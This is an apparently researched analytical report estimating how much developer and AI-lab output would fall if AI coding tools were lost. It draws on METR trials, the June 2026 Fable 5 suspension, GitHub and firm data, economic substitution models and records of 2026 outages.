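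Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it, adding, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

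Both habits make the measured saving too small. The lower pay probably added to the problem, because a developer willing to work a day without AI at the old rate might refuse at a third of that rate. METR cut the rate while the tools were improving, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of lower pay from the effect of developers' higher expectations of AI.

Agents also made time hard to measure. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes describing a task to an agent, works on something else for an hour while it runs, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The developer could honestly report either 30 minutes or 90. If the task takes an hour by hand, AI halved the time by the first count and increased it by 50% by the second. Several participants told METR they had trouble with this kind of reporting, which affects everyone who runs more than one agent at once.

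METR judged the study's remaining problems to be smaller. Some developers left tasks unfinished when randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the hours recorded for work without AI are too low. Some developers also said their finished code differed in quality or number of tests depending on whether they had used AI, which a comparison of hours doesn't measure.

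METR concludes that AI was probably speeding up open-source developers by early 2026. It says its estimate is probably a lower bound, but that the data are only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

### How many developers refused?

Some posts about the trial wrongly said that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not claimed this. The 18% figure is for ten people, and METR could not rule out that AI had slowed them down.

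The other mistake was to say that most developers now refuse to work without AI. Feedbagel's *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data*, a page on a news aggregator, carried a link with the headline "Study finds most developers refuse to code without AI". Bowley's summary, that developers "won't work without it", also goes too far. METR gave no figure for refusals beyond saying that the share had grown. Its 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers in the trial who held back some tasks, so at least half held back none. All 57 had joined knowing that a coin flip would assign some of their work to be done without AI. METR thinks that selection affects a minority of developers and a minority of tasks, though the missing developers include the heaviest users, whose loss from working without AI would be the most interesting to measure.

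A refusal is also weak evidence about the size of the loss. It shows that a developer expects manual work to be slow or dislikes it, and the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about the speed. In the Uber comparison, someone used to taking cars may hate walking across the city but still walks as fast as before. In the terms of the first section, a developer in that position would have a large withdrawal loss and no dependence.

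The forum post *cyborg evals* makes the stronger claim that an engineer today would be significantly slower without AI than engineers were before language models existed. It illustrates this with a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and now takes 20, but these numbers aren't measurements. METR's trials can't test the claim because they compare habitual AI users working with and without AI. A test would need to have today's developers work without AI on tasks that equally skilled people had completed before AI tools were common, then compare the times.

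### Ten tasks, three of them missing

A trial can miss a very large effect if developers withhold even a few tasks. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take 2 hours with AI, or 20 hours in total. Without AI, seven would still take 2 hours each and the other three would take 20 hours each, for a total of 74 hours. AI would make this developer 3.7 times as fast across all ten tasks, and losing it would reduce output by 73%. But if the developer withheld the three tasks that take longer without AI, the remaining seven would take 14 hours with or without it, and the trial would show no effect.

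| Hard tasks withheld | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Measured speed-up | Implied withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 74 | 3.7x | 73% |
| 1 | 18 | 54 | 3x | 67% |
| 2 | 16 | 34 | 2.1x | 53% |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 1x | 0% |

The developer submits 70% of the tasks, but the whole speed-up comes from the 30% they withhold. METR's remark that only a minority of tasks are missing is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Withholding the three tasks would conceal much less if they were more like the submitted ones. For example, if each took 4 hours by hand instead of 20, the true speed-up would be only 1.3x.

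The averaging method also affects the estimate, even when nobody withholds anything. In its first trial, METR estimated the effect from the logarithm of each task's time, which gives equal weight to equal proportional changes in short and long tasks. On these ten tasks, that method gives about 2x, because three become ten times as fast and seven don't change. The 3.7x compares total hours, so it gives long tasks more weight. The total is the relevant figure for a firm that wants to know how many extra hours it would need without AI, and a trial that reports an average over tasks can understate it.

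### Would anyone do the three tasks by hand?

The 73% loss assumes that the developer would spend 60 hours doing the three hard tasks manually. A developer who had the choice might well drop them. METR's distinction between uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value applies here, because the developer may have taken on these three tasks only when AI made them quick.

Suppose that each ordinary task is worth $100, and that without AI the developer replaces each hard task with another two-hour job worth $80. The seven ordinary tasks and three replacements take the same 20 hours and are worth $940 in total. If the hard tasks were worth $100 each, the original list was worth $1,000, so losing AI reduces the value of the work by 6%. If they were worth $500 each, the list was worth $2,200 and the loss is 57%. Doing one hard task by hand would take all 20 hours, so it makes sense only if that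 task is worth more than $940.

A trial that made developers submit every task would therefore have the opposite fault. It would time people on 20-hour jobs that they would never have started without AI, and report a 73% loss for someone who would really lose 6%. But some of the withheld tasks may be repairs that have to be done however long they take, and for those the full 18 extra hours count. The developer who avoided submitting such tasks told METR how long they would take by hand, but that doesn't show whether they would be worth doing that way.

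METR has considered several solutions to this problem. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept manual work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from picking which tasks to submit, but fewer people would accept the chance of working entirely by hand, and the estimates would be less precise. METR could also give everyone the same task, which it had avoided in its first trial to keep the work realistic. In its next experiment, METR did give everyone the same task, and it no longer asked anyone to work without AI.

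### Falling back to an older model

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026) or Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, and speeding it up is ordinary work for an AI research engineer.

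The people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Switching back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 on this task would therefore mean a withdrawal loss of about 45%.

The design avoids several of the faults that spoiled the second trial. Participants can't hold back hard tasks, because METR chose the only task. Nobody has to give up AI, so people have less reason to refuse to take part. METR counts the hours a person works, which avoids having to decide what to report while an agent runs by itself.

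However, the result describes one task, and an unusual one, because an agent can measure a script's running time again after every change, while much software work has no such score. METR calls the experiment a pilot and published it as a research note, a format that gets less review than its research posts.

A newer model can also reach a given result much sooner than an older one but finish with only a slightly better result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the script takes 100 minutes to run at the start. The Opus group cuts that to 20 minutes after eight hours. The Fable group gets there after 4.4 hours but then saves only two more minutes. The newer model is 1.8 times as fast at reaching 20 minutes, but a firm with only the older model ends the day with a script that takes 20 minutes instead of 18. The firm would lose much more if the Fable group kept finding large savings.

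The pilot measures the loss of only the newest model, which is part of what a developer would lose without any AI. If the older model makes a developer twice as fast as working by hand, and the newest is 1.8 times as fast as the older one, the newest makes them 3.6 times as fast as working by hand. Falling back to the older model would then reduce output by 44%, and losing all AI would reduce it by 72%. The twofold speedup is an assumption, and METR's earlier trials can't be used to estimate it because they used different tasks and older tools.

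### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export control directive suspended access to it for every customer. Access returned on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treated the 19 days as a natural experiment on what happens when people lose one model and keep the rest.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add a line to a code change naming the model that helped write it. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers on GitHub who used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. During the suspension, most of the Fable users switched to Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that tests whether a model can resolve real software issues, Fable 5 had beaten that model by 10.8 points.

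| Period | Share of the developers' pull requests that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Three days after release | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| Two weeks after access returned | 26.9% |

Hua measured the share of pull requests merged within seven days. In a difference-in-differences comparison, this share was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had Fable 5 than during the suspension, with a margin of error from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Hua also compared the suspension with the weeks before the release. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the difference should have been about zero. It was 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error but larger than the model's estimated effect.

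Hua then looked at five upgrades in which developers chose to move to a newer Claude model. Among 1,208 people who switched, the merge rate changed by -0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from -1.9 to +0.2. Automated tests failed about as often as before.

However, the merge rate is a poor measure of lost speed, because it stays the same if a developer takes three hours to finish and merge a change that used to take two. Before the release, these developers were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests, so a better model had little room to improve the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, and 90% had no approval from another account, so those merges show only that the author thought the work was finished.

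Counts of finished work are more informative here, although Hua could estimate them properly only for the upgrades. Developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who stayed, with a margin of error from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. If the effect is the same size in reverse, going back one version would reduce output by about 2%, and by at most about 9%. During the suspension, the Fable users opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 after access returned. These daily counts show no sign of a slump, but Hua had no reliable comparison group for them.

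The suspension also came too early to test reliance on Fable 5. Developers had used it for only three days, too little time to change which tasks they took on or to forget how to work without it. When it came back, they used it for about a quarter of their pull requests, which suggests that other models were good enough for most of their work or that they preferred to save Fable 5 for particular jobs. The developers Hua could identify are also unusual, because they adopted a model within days of its release and left its name in their pull requests. Only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code include the model's name.

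### Why 1.8x and almost nothing can both be right

METR measured a 1.8x speed-up on one task, while Hua found almost no difference across thousands of pull requests. This is partly because METR compared models that were further apart. It compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, which is two versions older than the Opus 4.8 that most developers fell back to in June, while most of the upgrades Hua studied were a single version.

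Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic that Hua cites, more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. The developers in Hua's data also did not set harder tasks after an upgrade. The length of their task descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of new features all stayed about the same. But Hua looked at only the week before and the week after each upgrade, and people may need longer to learn what a new model can do.

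METR's task was different because a fast script can nearly always be made faster, so a better model can help throughout the eight hours. Other knowledge work seems closer to Hua's case than to METR's. Hua cites an experiment by Merali in which consultants, data analysts and managers did assigned tasks with different models, and a year of model progress cut the time they took by about 8%.

In the ten-task example, both results could hold for the same developer. Suppose the older model handles the seven ordinary tasks as quickly as the newest one but needs 4 hours instead of 2 for each of the three hard ones. Switching to it would then raise the total from 20 hours to 26 and cut output by 23%, compared with 73% without any AI. The loss on the hard tasks alone would be 50%, close to what METR found. There would be no loss on the ordinary tasks, so a developer who did only those would not notice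 losing the newest model. In all of these cases the developer could still finish and merge every change, so the merge rate would stay at 100%.

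## How much of the lost coding speed would become lost software?

A developer who loses an AI coding tool writes code more slowly, but deciding what to build, reviewing changes and publishing releases take no longer unless AI had sped them up too.

Suppose a feature used to take a developer four hours of coding and four hours of other work, and an agent makes the coding three times as fast. The feature now takes 5 hours and 20 minutes, and without the agent it would take eight hours again. The developer would lose 67% of their coding speed but finish only 33% fewer features, so about half of the lost coding speed would become lost software.

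That calculation assumes that every feature needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. When coding gets faster, developers may do more of it in place of other work, for instance by building three rough versions of a screen instead of meeting to decide which one to build. The more they can do this, the more they gain from the tool and the more they lose without it.

### How much of the job is coding?

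In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR used a standard economic model that allows for such changes:

U = [b × g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1))

U is the uplift in a person's total output, b is the share of their time they spent coding before AI, and g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The elasticity of substitution, s, describes how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. If s = 0, extra code can't make up for any of it. The model assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that people divide their time in the way that produces the most value.

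For someone who spent half their time coding before AI and now codes three times as fast, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift | Withdrawal loss | Share of time spent coding with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 1.5x | 33% | 25% |
| s close to 1 | 1.7x | 42% | 50% |
| s = 2 | 2x | 50% | 75% |

The losses use the simple conversion, 1 − 1/U, so they leave out dependence. The formula is undefined at s = 1, but as s approaches 1 the uplift approaches g^b, which here is the square root of 3. The engineer in METR's example of documents and pull requests is the same case with g = 5, so the value of that work rose 2.24x, the square root of 5.

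At s = 0, the uplift can't exceed 2x and the loss can't exceed 50%, because the half of the job that isn't coding remains however fast coding becomes. The share of time spent coding matters as much as s. Someone who coded for a fifth of the week before AI would lose 13% of their output at s = 0 and 29% at s = 2.

Kwa applied the model to Anthropic. *When AI Builds Itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If merged code were the right measure of output, losing AI would reduce output by 88%. Kwa assumed that the engineers had spent half their time coding before AI and estimated that their total output had risen about 2.8x, which implies a loss of 65%.

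That estimate hardly depends on s. The uplift is 2.75x at s = 0.5 and 3.07x at s = 3. When s is low, extra code is a poor substitute for other work, so engineers would have cut their coding hours and would need a much larger speed-up to produce eight times the code. At s = 0.5, they would be coding 23 times as fast and spending 17% of their time on it, compared with 4.2 times as fast and 95% of their time at s = 3.

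The loss depends much more on whether the extra code is as useful as the old code. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per finished task when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's engineers also write 1.83 times as many lines as they need, the middle of that range, they produce 4.4 times as much useful code as before. If the model also assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, this gives an uplift of about 1.8x to 2.1x, or a loss of roughly half. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x, or a loss of 60%, but others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion.

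### Work that nobody would do by hand

A firm could also measure the speed-up directly, by estimating how long its AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. METR tried this on 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR compared those estimates with the time its staff had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed a message. The estimated speed-up per person ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x.

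If 13x were an uplift, this person would lose 92% of their output without AI. METR considers the figures a soft upper bound, partly because, in a check of 34 transcripts, the language model usually estimated longer times than people did. The model also estimated times for a generic experienced engineer, while staff mostly do work they specialise in and would finish sooner.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the workday. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a 4x speed-up and four hours in meetings, which AI doesn't shorten. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 20 hours, so the speed-up for the whole day is 2.5x. Losing AI would reduce the researcher's speed by 60% over the whole day, compared with 75% for the coding alone.

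Some of the coding would not have happened at all without AI. METR looked at eight pull requests from one staff member, who would have skipped the equivalent of three and a half of them. Those made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. If the same were true of the researcher with the meetings, 7.5 of the 16 hours of coding would be work that the researcher wouldn't miss much. The rest of the day's list would have taken 12.5 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.56x and a loss of 36%. The 36% figure treats the extra work as worthless, so the true loss for this researcher would be between 36% and 60%.

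### From commits to releases

In Kwa's model, one person divides their time between coding and everything else, but in most projects the later stages also involve other people. Demirer and colleagues measured what happened at each stage when more than 100,000 GitHub developers adopted AI. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects that developers contributed to rose by only 50%, and releases by only 30%.

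| Stage | Output with all three generations of tools | Implied withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9x | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8x | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5x | 60% |
| Projects | 1.5x | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3x | 23% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, which means that extra code adds little unless people also do more of the work that follows. Suppose a 1% increase in code normally raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. At this elasticity and with no extra human effort, doubling the code raises that output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The gain shrinks again at each later stage.

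Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 is lower than any value Kwa considers plausible for Anthropic, where the eightfold rise in code implies at least 0.5. The two figures describe different situations, because Demirer and colleagues hold the human effort at each stage fixed, while Kwa lets a researcher move hours from one kind of work to another. The value for a team that can't move people between jobs is closer to 0.25.

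The pass-through also depends on whether it is calculated from gains or losses. Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so about a sixth of the gain reached releases. Reversing those increases would cut commits by 64% and releases by 23%, so more than a third of the loss would reach releases. The two shares differ because the gains are percentages of the lower starting level and the losses are percentages of the higher level reached.

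These losses may not fully apply to a working team. The cumulative figures match the sum of separate effects on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025, so they don't describe one group that adopted all three kinds of tool. Demirer and colleagues also average each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. In the most active quarter of agent users, interactive agents raised commits by 62% and autonomous agents by 7%. In the least active quarter, the figures were 217% and 105%. Losing agents would therefore remove about 41% of the busiest developers' commits and about 76% of the least busy developers' commits. A firm's full-time programmers are probably more like the busiest group.

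The release figure is less certain than the others. The researchers could calculate it only for developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which leaves out most of the sample. Among developers who adopted interactive agents, releases rose 29% for those using Claude Code and close to zero for those using GitHub's agent or Codex. Claude Code's users may have been more skilled, or they may have gained more from the tool. If the estimates for the other two groups are right, those developers could publish about as many releases without their agents.

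Demirer and colleagues tested whether adoption merely coincided with busy periods by applying the same method to two tools that don't use AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. After developers adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer, commits showed a lasting rise of 23%. Docker itself may make developers more productive, so busy periods could plausibly account for at most 23%, far below the 109% for interactive agents.

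Even software that gets released may reach few people. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has increased sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four, and a larger share of them fail to attract even a modest number of users. If developers lost AI and stopped making the extra applications, most users might not notice. They would be more likely to notice slower repairs to existing software, which these figures don't cover.

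Some projects became less active after adopting AI. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs saved alongside the code to date AI's arrival in 608 public projects. Projects averaged 19.2 commits a month before their first saved chat and 7.7 afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and most of the projects were young, so many might have slowed down anyway after an early burst of work. When the researchers modelled each project's trend over time, the change in the main group wasn't statistically significant. In 114 larger and more mature projects, commits rose briefly after adoption and then declined significantly. The study is weak evidence that AI made projects less productive, and it gives no reason to expect that removing AI would revive them.

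### Review inside companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using data from Jellyfish, a company that analyses the work of engineering teams. The data run from January 2021 to March 2026 and cover the whole development process, from lines of code to finished features. They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all.

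After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and made 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton also counted resolved issues, which firms close when the code goes into use, and completed epics, which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the average issue had become larger.

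These estimates imply that without agents, firms would produce about 23% fewer lines of code and 19% fewer pull requests, but resolve at most 11% fewer issues. These are averages over firms where some developers hardly used the tools, so a heavy user would lose more.

Chen and Stratton point to code review to explain why agents increased software output less than code output. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to check, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Losing agents would relieve reviewers of some of that work, which is one reason a firm might lose less software than code.

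### Two AI laboratories

An AI laboratory's main product is better models. Making them takes computing power and research judgement as well as code, so faster coding may have only a small effect.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The main evidence is an index of many benchmarks, which showed 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8.

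The result depends on which models METR counts. It falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7x to 1.9x, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

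METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, losing 80% of the increase would cut it from 2x to 1.2x, a loss of 40%. The loss would be 18% if the pace has risen to only 1.3x, and 53% if it has tripled. Anthropic's staff already used AI tools during the earlier period, so the loss from going without AI entirely would be larger than these figures suggest.

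If a laboratory's progress depends on labour and computing power in the proportions that Kwa's note takes from another researcher, a 2.83x uplift in researchers' output speeds up overall progress by only 1.77x. Losing that uplift would slow progress by roughly 44%. This is close to the 40% from METR's assessment, but both estimates have such wide ranges that the match may be luck.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported in November. He was not giving a measurement, so his statement can't be used to calculate how much progress the laboratory would lose without AI. The report also links AI to a faster launch schedule, but a laboratory can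 launch models more often without improving them any faster.

### Would taking AI away undo the gain?

The losses estimated so far in this section all come from reversing a gain. If a team's output rose 50% when it adopted AI, it would lose 33% of its current output without AI and be back where it started. That holds only if people go back to dividing their work as they did before AI. Chen and Stratton, and Demirer and colleagues, measured what happened after people adopted AI, so we can't tell from their results whether people would do this after losing it.

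In the earlier example, a feature took four hours of coding by hand and four of other work. With the agent, the developer spends two hours of an eight-hour day on coding and six on other work, and finishes one and a half features. On the day the agent disappears, two hours of coding by hand produce only half a feature's code. If the other six hours stay committed to meetings, design and review, the developer finishes half a feature, a loss of 67%. Moving two of those hours back to coding restores the old rate of one feature a day and cuts the loss to 33%.

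| Elasticity of substitution | Loss once hours have moved back | Loss while hours stay as they were with AI |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 33% | 67% |
| s close to 1 | 42% | 42% |
| s = 2 | 50% | 53% |

The table uses the same assumptions as before: developers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI made coding three times as fast. The losses differ most where code can't replace other work, which is also where AI had produced the smallest gain. So even if little of the coding speed-up turned into extra software when developers adopted AI, that can be a misleading guide to the first weeks after they lose it.

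One person can move two hours back to coding by cancelling some meetings. A firm that has turned programmers into reviewers, or hired people to write specifications for agents, needs longer to switch back. Demirer and colleagues' model gives a similar result for a whole team. In the earlier example, doubling the code raised the next stage's output by 21%. If the team then reorganizes to rebalance code and human effort, halving the code reduces that output by 39%, compared with the 17% reduction that would simply reverse the earlier gain.

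Losing AI tools could temporarily slow even a firm whose finished output didn't measurably rise when it adopted them. If its engineers now spend their time directing and checking AI's code, they would have to go back to writing code by hand, and the firm would produce less than usual until they had readjusted.

A backlog of unreviewed work can delay the loss. Suppose a team merges 40 pull requests a week and has 40 more waiting for review. If its agents stop and its developers write only 20 a week by hand, reviewers can still merge 40 a week for two weeks by working through the backlog, after which the rate drops to 20. This might get the team through a short outage, or the last days of a month in which it has reached its spending cap. The delay is shorter if reviewers send many of the waiting changes back for revision, because people must then make the corrections that agents would have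 made.

Staffing matters over a longer period, because a firm that has kept its engineers can return to its old output once they have readjusted. If a firm has cut its engineers by a tenth and the rest each produce 1.5 times as much with AI, it produces 1.35 times its old output. Without AI, it would fall to 90% of the old level. That is a 33% loss from current output, the same as for a firm that kept everyone, but this firm would have to hire to recover its old output. In Chen and Stratton's data, total employment didn't change measurably after firms adopted agents, and they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a cut of up to 13.8%.

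## What happens to developers when their AI tools fail today?

Outages come without warning, so a team has no time to move people back from reviewing code to writing it. Most outages end within hours. How much work a team loses therefore depends mainly on whether its developers can switch to another tool and whether they can catch up later.

### How often the tools fail

Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, looked at user reports for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot. It called a day seriously disrupted for an app if users sent more than ten times the app's median number of daily reports. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* counts six such days across the four apps in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and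 ChatGPT two.

Part of Claude's increase comes from its growth in users. It received almost no reports in early 2025 and began receiving them steadily only in mid-July. As an app gains users, the same fault produces more reports, which can push a day over a threshold based partly on quieter months. ChatGPT's median is above 1,000 reports a day, so a day needs more than 10,000 to count as disrupted.

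Reports are also a poor measure of how bad a fault is. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 US reports at its peak and Claude about 1,400, although Claude's problems lasted longer, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Reports don't identify the cause either. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) points out that a failed prompt or a stalled coding task can come from the model, the login system or the underlying cloud provider. Downdetector reports also don't include how much work users missed. They are most useful for timing, because users often notice a fault before the company announces it.

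The companies' own figures suggest much less downtime. On 4 September, Anthropic's status page put Claude Code's availability over the previous 90 days at 99.44%, or about 12 hours of downtime. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calculated that the Claude API, which other software uses to access the models, had about 20 hours of downtime over 90 days earlier in the year. *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026), from IsDown, a company that monitors status pages, adds up the length of every incident Anthropic posted that month, including those that affected only one model, and gets 282 hours.

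Official availability percentages can leave out long disruptions. OpenAI reported 100% availability for Codex over the same 90 days, which included an outage on 23 July. OpenAI said some Codex and ChatGPT users had errors that day over a period of nearly seven hours.

Even so, outages take up a small part of a developer's working time. If Claude Code's 12 hours of outages had been spread evenly across day and night, someone working 40 hours a week would have been working during about three of them in the quarter. If all 12 had fallen in working hours, they would have taken up about 2.4% of the developer's working time. A developer who loses 60% of their output whenever the tool is down would then lose about 1.4% of the quarter's output, if they made up none of it later.

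### Three outages in 2026

On 24 February, Claude users reported errors in its chat and developer tools. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* puts the peak at more than 4,700 reports but gives no time of day. Anthropic posted at least two incidents that day, both affecting Claude Code through the model Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic resolved one within a few minutes that morning. The other, reported in Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), lasted from about 12:22 to 13:10 UTC. It is unclear whether either was the outage NDTV describes. The next day, an incident reported in Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) lasted nearly two and a half hours.

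On Thursday 3 September, several providers failed at once. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok to go down together. The table combines the times in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) with those in Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
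|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, including Claude Code | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | Shortly after 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Main fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | Google announced no incident |

All four services may have been having problems at once for about half an hour, though the Gemini times come from outside monitoring of failed requests. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that no company has linked the incidents. The Claude and Grok problems may be connected. They began four minutes apart, and SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners". Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* in May that Anthropic had secured a large amount of computing capacity from SpaceX. But neither Anthropic nor SpaceXAI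 has confirmed that Claude was running in Memphis that morning.

Claude failed again on 29 September, with errors starting at 14:00 UTC, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). Anthropic posted its first notice at 14:21. By 14:36 it had contained the original fault, and existing conversations mostly worked again. A second fault then stopped many people from signing in or starting new Claude Code sessions, and Anthropic asked signed-in users not to sign out. Most services were back by 14:59. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) puts the outage at about two hours, because Anthropic didn't close the incident until 16:27. A developer with an open session could have lost little more than half an hour, and one who needed a new session could have lost an hour.

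### What developers said they did

The evidence is a handful of social-media posts that journalists picked out. In February, some people wrote online that Claude was like electricity for their work and that they couldn't proceed without it, which in effect meant waiting. Others described delays in writing code, and one person advised adapting. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reproduces a post from the September outage in which an X user, looking for a substitute, complained that Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only coding model left.

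None of the people quoted describes going back to writing code by hand, but that doesn't mean nobody did. Developers who switch to another tool or code by hand have less time to post about a failure than those who are stuck.

The best-known reaction came from Yuchen Jin, a startup founder, who wrote in February that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped 90% and that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. NDTV describes the 90% claim as a joke. A literal 90% drop would mean that AI had made the region's developers ten times as productive, assuming they were no worse at working without it than before they adopted it. Nearly all of their output would also have to come from people who used Claude and had no substitute.

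The time of day matters too. The longer of the two incidents Anthropic posted on 24 February ran from 4:22 to 5:10 a.m. California time. Testing the claim would require hourly records of what developers there produced, information on which of them relied on Claude, and a comparison with similar developers who didn't.

Jin's second remark is more believable, but it is only about typing. Someone who has typed no code for two months may have described, checked and corrected a lot of it, and may or may not be able to write it by hand.

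### Switching to another provider

A developer with a second tool ready loses only the difference in speed between the two tools, plus the time it takes to switch. Suppose a developer works 2.5 times as fast as by hand with their usual agent, and twice as fast with a backup. Using the backup cuts their output by 20%, compared with 60% for working by hand. Switching also takes 15 minutes, because the developer has to sign in, open the project and explain the half-finished task again.

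| Length of outage | Loss working by hand | Loss after switching |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 60% | 30% |

With these numbers, switching pays off only if the outage lasts more than half an hour, and nobody knows at the start how long it will last. Developers may not even know there is an outage. On 29 September, Anthropic posted its first notice 21 minutes after the errors began. On 3 September, OpenAI took about 15 minutes to post one, according to the times in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

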